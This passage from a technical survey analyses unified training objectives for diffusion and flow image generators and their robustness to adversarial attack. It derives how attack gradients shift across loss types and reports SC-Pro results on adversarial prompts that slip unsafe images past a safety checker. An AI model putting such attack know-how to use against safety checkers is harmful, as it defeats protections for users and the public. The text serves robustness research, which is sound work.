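$$\mathbb{E}\Big[c(t)\,\big\|f_\theta(x_t,t) - f_{\theta'}(x_s,s)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $c(t)$ gives different times different weights, and $\theta'$ is a copy of the network's weights that receives no gradient.

The developer chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda=0$, the second point is the photograph, so the network learns to predict clean pictures, which is the same as flow matching except for how times are weighted. With $\lambda=0.5$, the estimate at $t=0.2$ has to match the one at $s=0.6$. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the two points move closer together and the network learns to make matching predictions at neighbouring points, like a consistency model. The two estimates are then almost equal, and subtracting them loses numerical precision. UCGM therefore compares points 0.005 on either side of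 $t$ and clips the resulting slope.

The sampler is also shared. At each step it calculates the data estimate $\hat x$ and the noise estimate $\hat e$, then mixes them again for the next time $t'$:

$$x_{t'} = t'\hat x + (1-t')\big(\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\hat e + \sqrt{\rho}\;e_{\text{new}}\big)$$

With $\rho=0$ this is an Euler step, and with $\rho=1$ the sampler replaces all the noise. Sun, Jiang and Lin got the best images with $\rho=\lambda$. Their many-step models therefore sample deterministically, while their few-step models draw fresh noise between steps.

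The table shows FID on ImageNet at $512 \times 512$ pixels, for models with 675 million parameters and the same autoencoder:

| Network evaluations | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.48 | – |
| 20 | 1.68 | – |
| 8 | 3.07 | – |
| 4 | 74.0 | – |
| 2 | – | 1.75 |
| 1 | – | 2.42 |

The many-step model is useless with four evaluations. In a lower-resolution test, the model with $\lambda=1$ was best at two steps and the one with $\lambda=0.5$ was best at 16. So the framework's models share a training procedure, but each setting of $\lambda$ produces a network with its own weights. The sampler can also improve models that other researchers trained. It lowered one such model's FID from 1.26 with 250 steps to 1.06 with 40.

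Sun, Jiang and Lin say that their models "maintain robustness" with very few steps, meaning that FID stays low. They don't test the models against an attacker. The models also take one of ImageNet's 1,000 class labels instead of a prompt, so attacks that misspell words in a prompt don't apply. The paper leaves text-to-image generation to future work.

One feature of UCGM would matter for prompt attacks if someone did build a text-to-image version. UCGM avoids the cost of classifier-free guidance by exaggerating the training target instead, replacing the photograph $x$ for most of the path with

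$$x + \zeta\,\big(f(x_t,t,c) - f(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

When $\lambda=0$, a network that fits this target perfectly behaves like an ordinary one with guidance strength $1/(1-\zeta)$. For $\zeta=0.45$, a value from the paper's tests, that strength is about 1.8. Guidance increases the effect of a changed prompt, and this increase is then part of the weights, so switching guidance off during sampling wouldn't remove it.

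### Rewriting an attack for another kind of model

What follows is a derivation. It doesn't test whether attacks transfer. On the straight path, a velocity determines both the noise estimate and the data estimate:

$$\hat e = x_t - t\,v, \qquad \hat x = x_t + (1-t)\,v$$

*Beyond Trajectory Matching* (2026) shows that on other paths, too, any one of the velocity, the noise estimate, the data estimate and the gradient of the log density determines the other three. *Learning Anisotropic Prediction Targets for Flow Models* (2026) points out that after conversion, all four can be used with the same sampler.

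If an altered prompt changes the velocity by $d$ at a given point, the noise estimate changes by $-td$ and the data estimate by $(1-t)d$. The attack therefore affects almost only the data estimate near pure noise, and almost only the noise estimate near the data.

The training loss follows the same rule. If the velocity's squared error is $E$, the squared error is $t^2E$ for noise and $(1-t)^2E$ for data. An attacker who raises the training loss therefore gives different times different weights, depending on which loss they copy:

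| Loss | $t=0.1$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Data | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

This can reverse the direction in which the attack changes a pixel. Suppose raising a pixel's value increases the velocity loss at a rate of 1 at $t=0.2$ and decreases it at a rate of 0.5 at $t=0.8$. The sum is $+0.5$, so an attack on the velocity loss raises the pixel's value. With the noise loss, the sum is $0.04 - 0.32 = -0.28$, so the attack lowers the pixel's value.

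The weighting doesn't affect AdvDM, however, because AdvDM samples a single time $t$ per update and keeps only the sign of the gradient. Multiplying by $t^2$ doesn't change that sign, so with the same network and random draws, all three losses would produce identical perturbations. The weights matter when an attack averages gradients over several values of $t$ before taking the sign. An attacker can then cancel the unwanted weight by dividing the noise loss by $t^2$.

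All of this applies to a single trained network. Two networks trained on different targets make different errors, even if their ideal outputs are equivalent. Ranganath and Singhal explain that the choice of target changes how the optimisation behaves, because the targets scale differently with time. Converting between targets can also be numerically unstable. Computing a velocity from a data estimate requires dividing by $1-t$, which *Asymmetric Flow Models* (2026) identifies as a problem close to the data.

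Near pure noise, predicting noise amplifies a network's errors far more than predicting velocity or data. Li, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correlation Analysis of Generative Models*, calculate how much each type of model amplifies its network's error when it produces the final image in a single step. On the straight path, the factor is $1-t$ for a velocity network, 1 for a data network and $(1-t)/t$ for a noise network. At $t=0.01$, the noise network's factor is 99. They note that later steps can correct the error in a many-step sampler, but a one-step generator has no later steps.

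This doesn't mean an attacker has 99 times as much influence over a noise network. If the noise network has learned the same function as the velocity network, an altered prompt changes its output by only $td$, and dividing by $t$ restores the original effect. A noise network is at a disadvantage only if it responds to the attack more than it ideally should. Li, Zheng and Wang's analysis is purely theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often that happens.

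A shared objective also leaves the rest of the system unchanged. PhotoGuard's encoder attack and Rickrolling's altered text encoder don't use the denoiser's loss, so they don't depend on whether the denoiser predicts noise, data or velocity. Shared formulas can be less general in practice than in theory. VillanDiffusion covers several noise schedules and samplers with one backdoor formula, but its error rose when the sampler changed.

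A shared objective might help defenders more directly. UCGM compares data estimates, and the correct data estimate stays the same when someone adds a small change $d$ to the network's input. Developers could therefore write one adversarial training loss for every value of $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|d\|\le\eta} c(t)\,\big\|f_\theta(x_t+d,\,t) - f_{\theta'}(x_s,s)\big\|^2\Big]$$

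This approach differs from Wang and colleagues' consistency-model loss, which changes only the input to the model copy that supplies the target. Nobody seems to have tried the approach, and it would probably blur fine detail, as adversarial training did for diffusion models.

### Are few-step models easier to attack?

Fewer steps might make a generator more robust because errors compound fewer times. In the second section's example, each of ten Euler steps multiplied the gap between two paths by 1.2, so the final gap was 6.2 times the initial one. A single Euler step with the same velocities would multiply the gap by only 3.

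A one-step generator learns the complete map from noise to data, including all the amplification along the path, rather than taking one Euler step through the old velocity field. For the two data points −1 and +1, a perfect one-step model has the same boundary at 0 as a perfect many-step model, so it is just as sensitive there.

Real networks are smoother than this. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) attributes the blurry output of some distilled few-step models partly to a lower Lipschitz constant in the student network. The lower constant might well also make these models less sensitive to small input changes. Recent few-step models with sharper output may have lost this advantage.

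Few-step models might instead be easier to attack because exact gradients take less compute. A gradient through 20 network evaluations takes about ten times as much compute as one through two, so with the same compute an attacker can make ten times as many updates to the perturbation on the few-step model. Shorter chains also reduce the vanishing-gradient problem that SAGE works around. As Liu and Wei note, the compute needed for full gradients also makes robustness hard to evaluate, so a many-step model may seem more robust only because the attack on it was weaker.

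However, one-step models don't always take less compute to attack than multi-step models. *DRIFT* broke a ten-step robot policy with gradients from one step, and some one-step models are so deep that their gradients still take a lot of compute.

*SC-Pro* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a comparison. It took adversarial prompts designed to get unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL past a safety checker, and tested them on one-step models distilled from those generators. The attack transferred for 72.1% of the prompts on the model distilled from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 79.7% on the one distilled from SDXL. Park and colleagues expected this because a distilled model shares the original's architecture and learns to imitate its outputs.

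These figures measure transfer and don't show which model is more vulnerable. Attackers had optimised the prompts against the teachers, so some drop in attack success was likely even if the students were equally vulnerable. A fair comparison would also optimise prompts against the students and test those on the teachers.

Few-step models can also save the defender time. SC-Pro generates 16 images from slightly altered versions of a prompt's embedding and rejects the prompt if the safety checker flags too many of them. This works because adversarial prompts tend to fail when the embedding changes slightly. A faster version uses the one-step student to generate the 16 images, which cuts the time from 65.3 to 2.5 seconds. The table shows the percentage of prompts that passed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its built-in checker. SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion generate their prompts automatically,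 while people wrote the I2P prompts.

| Check | Ordinary prompts | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 98.7 | 67.3 | 30.3 | 48.7 |
| SC-Pro, original model | 88.7 | 18.7 | 2.8 | 12.3 |
| SC-Pro, one-step model | 90.8 | 32.5 | 8.8 | 54.8 |

More I2P prompts passed with the one-step model than with the checker alone. A prompt also passes if its images are harmless, so perhaps the student generated fewer unsafe images from these prompts than its teacher did. That would be a real difference in behaviour, but it would make the student a poor predictor of the teacher's images.

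UCGM would allow a better test. The 20-step model with $\lambda=0$ and the two-step model with $\lambda=1$ have the same size and autoencoder and nearly the same FID (1.68 and 1.75). Researchers could attack the initial noise of both with exact gradients, once with the same number of updates and once with the same total compute. They would have to hold constant the noise that the two-step model draws between its steps, or the comparison would confuse the effect of this randomness with the effect of the number of steps.

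### Adding a discriminator

Another way to combine model families is to train a flow model with a discriminator, as in a GAN. The resulting models have "adversarial" in their names but are unrelated to Adversarial Flow Matching, the attack on driving models.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, start from a weakness of ordinary GANs. The discriminator $D$ only checks whether the outputs look like data, so the generator $G$ is free to match noise arrays with pictures in any way, and the matching keeps changing during training. They add a term that favours outputs close to their starting noise:

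$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(D(G(e)) - D(x)\big)\big] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac1n\|G(e)-e\|^2\Big]$$

The second term steers the generator towards the optimal transport map, which minimizes the total squared distance between the noise and the outputs. It also pulls the outputs towards the noise, so its weight $\mu$ shrinks during training. On ImageNet at $256 \times 256$ pixels, the one-step model reached an FID of 2.38. A 112-layer version reached 1.94, which beat a 28-layer model that took four steps with the same total compute. An exact gradient through the 112-layer model would presumably take about as much compute as one through those four steps.

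Training also penalises the discriminator if its score changes too quickly with its input. This resembles a robustness measure, but it smooths the discriminator, which users do not run. The penalty does not limit how strongly the generator responds to a changed prompt or starting noise.

The transport term could have more effect. In the two-point example, the optimal transport map has a single boundary at 0, and about 8% of random starts lie within 0.1 of it. A GAN could instead switch between −1 and +1 at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. It would still produce each value half the time, so the adversarial loss wouldn't penalize it, but about 21% of starts would lie within 0.1 of a boundary. The transport term might therefore make a one-step generator less sensitive to changes in its noise than an ordinary GAN. This is only a hypothesis, and the term would give no advantage over flow matching, which has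 the same single boundary in this example.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, apply a discriminator to many-step models. It judges velocities by measuring how fast $D$ changes when the sample moves with velocity $v$:

$$D'(v) = \nabla_x D(x_t,t)\cdot v + \frac{\partial D}{\partial t}$$

The discriminator learns to output values near 1 for the correct velocities of training examples and near −1 for the generator's velocities, while the generator is trained to produce velocities that score near 1. The discriminator is meant to distinguish errors that lead to unrealistic pictures from harmless ones, which squared error treats alike when they are the same size.

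The method is mainly useful for improving existing models. Ten extra epochs of training with it lowered the FID of SiT, a flow-matching transformer, from 8.26 to 3.63 without guidance, while ten extra epochs of ordinary training instead raised it to 8.64. With the best guidance strength for each model, FID fell from 2.06 to 1.53. In text-to-image generation, scores on two tests of how well images match their prompts rose from 0.81 to 0.85 and from 83.7 to 85.2.

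Neither paper claims that its models resist malicious input, and their main results concern image quality and stable training. The most relevant passage is in *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, which remarks that a generator can exploit a fixed network that scores its images by producing artefacts that score well. This resembles an adversarial attack on that network, and training the network as a discriminator alongside the generator makes it harder. That protects the training process but does not protect the generator from malicious input by its users.

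The extra training could make the model more or less sensitive. SiT's best FID came at a guidance strength of 1.5 before this training and 1.3 afterwards, so the sampler would amplify a change in the conditioning slightly less. However, the network may now respond more strongly to the conditioning. Researchers could measure this by attacking three versions of SiT: the original, one with ten more epochs of ordinary training, and one with ten epochs of discriminator training. All three share an architecture and starting weights, so a clear difference between the last two would probably come from the discriminator.
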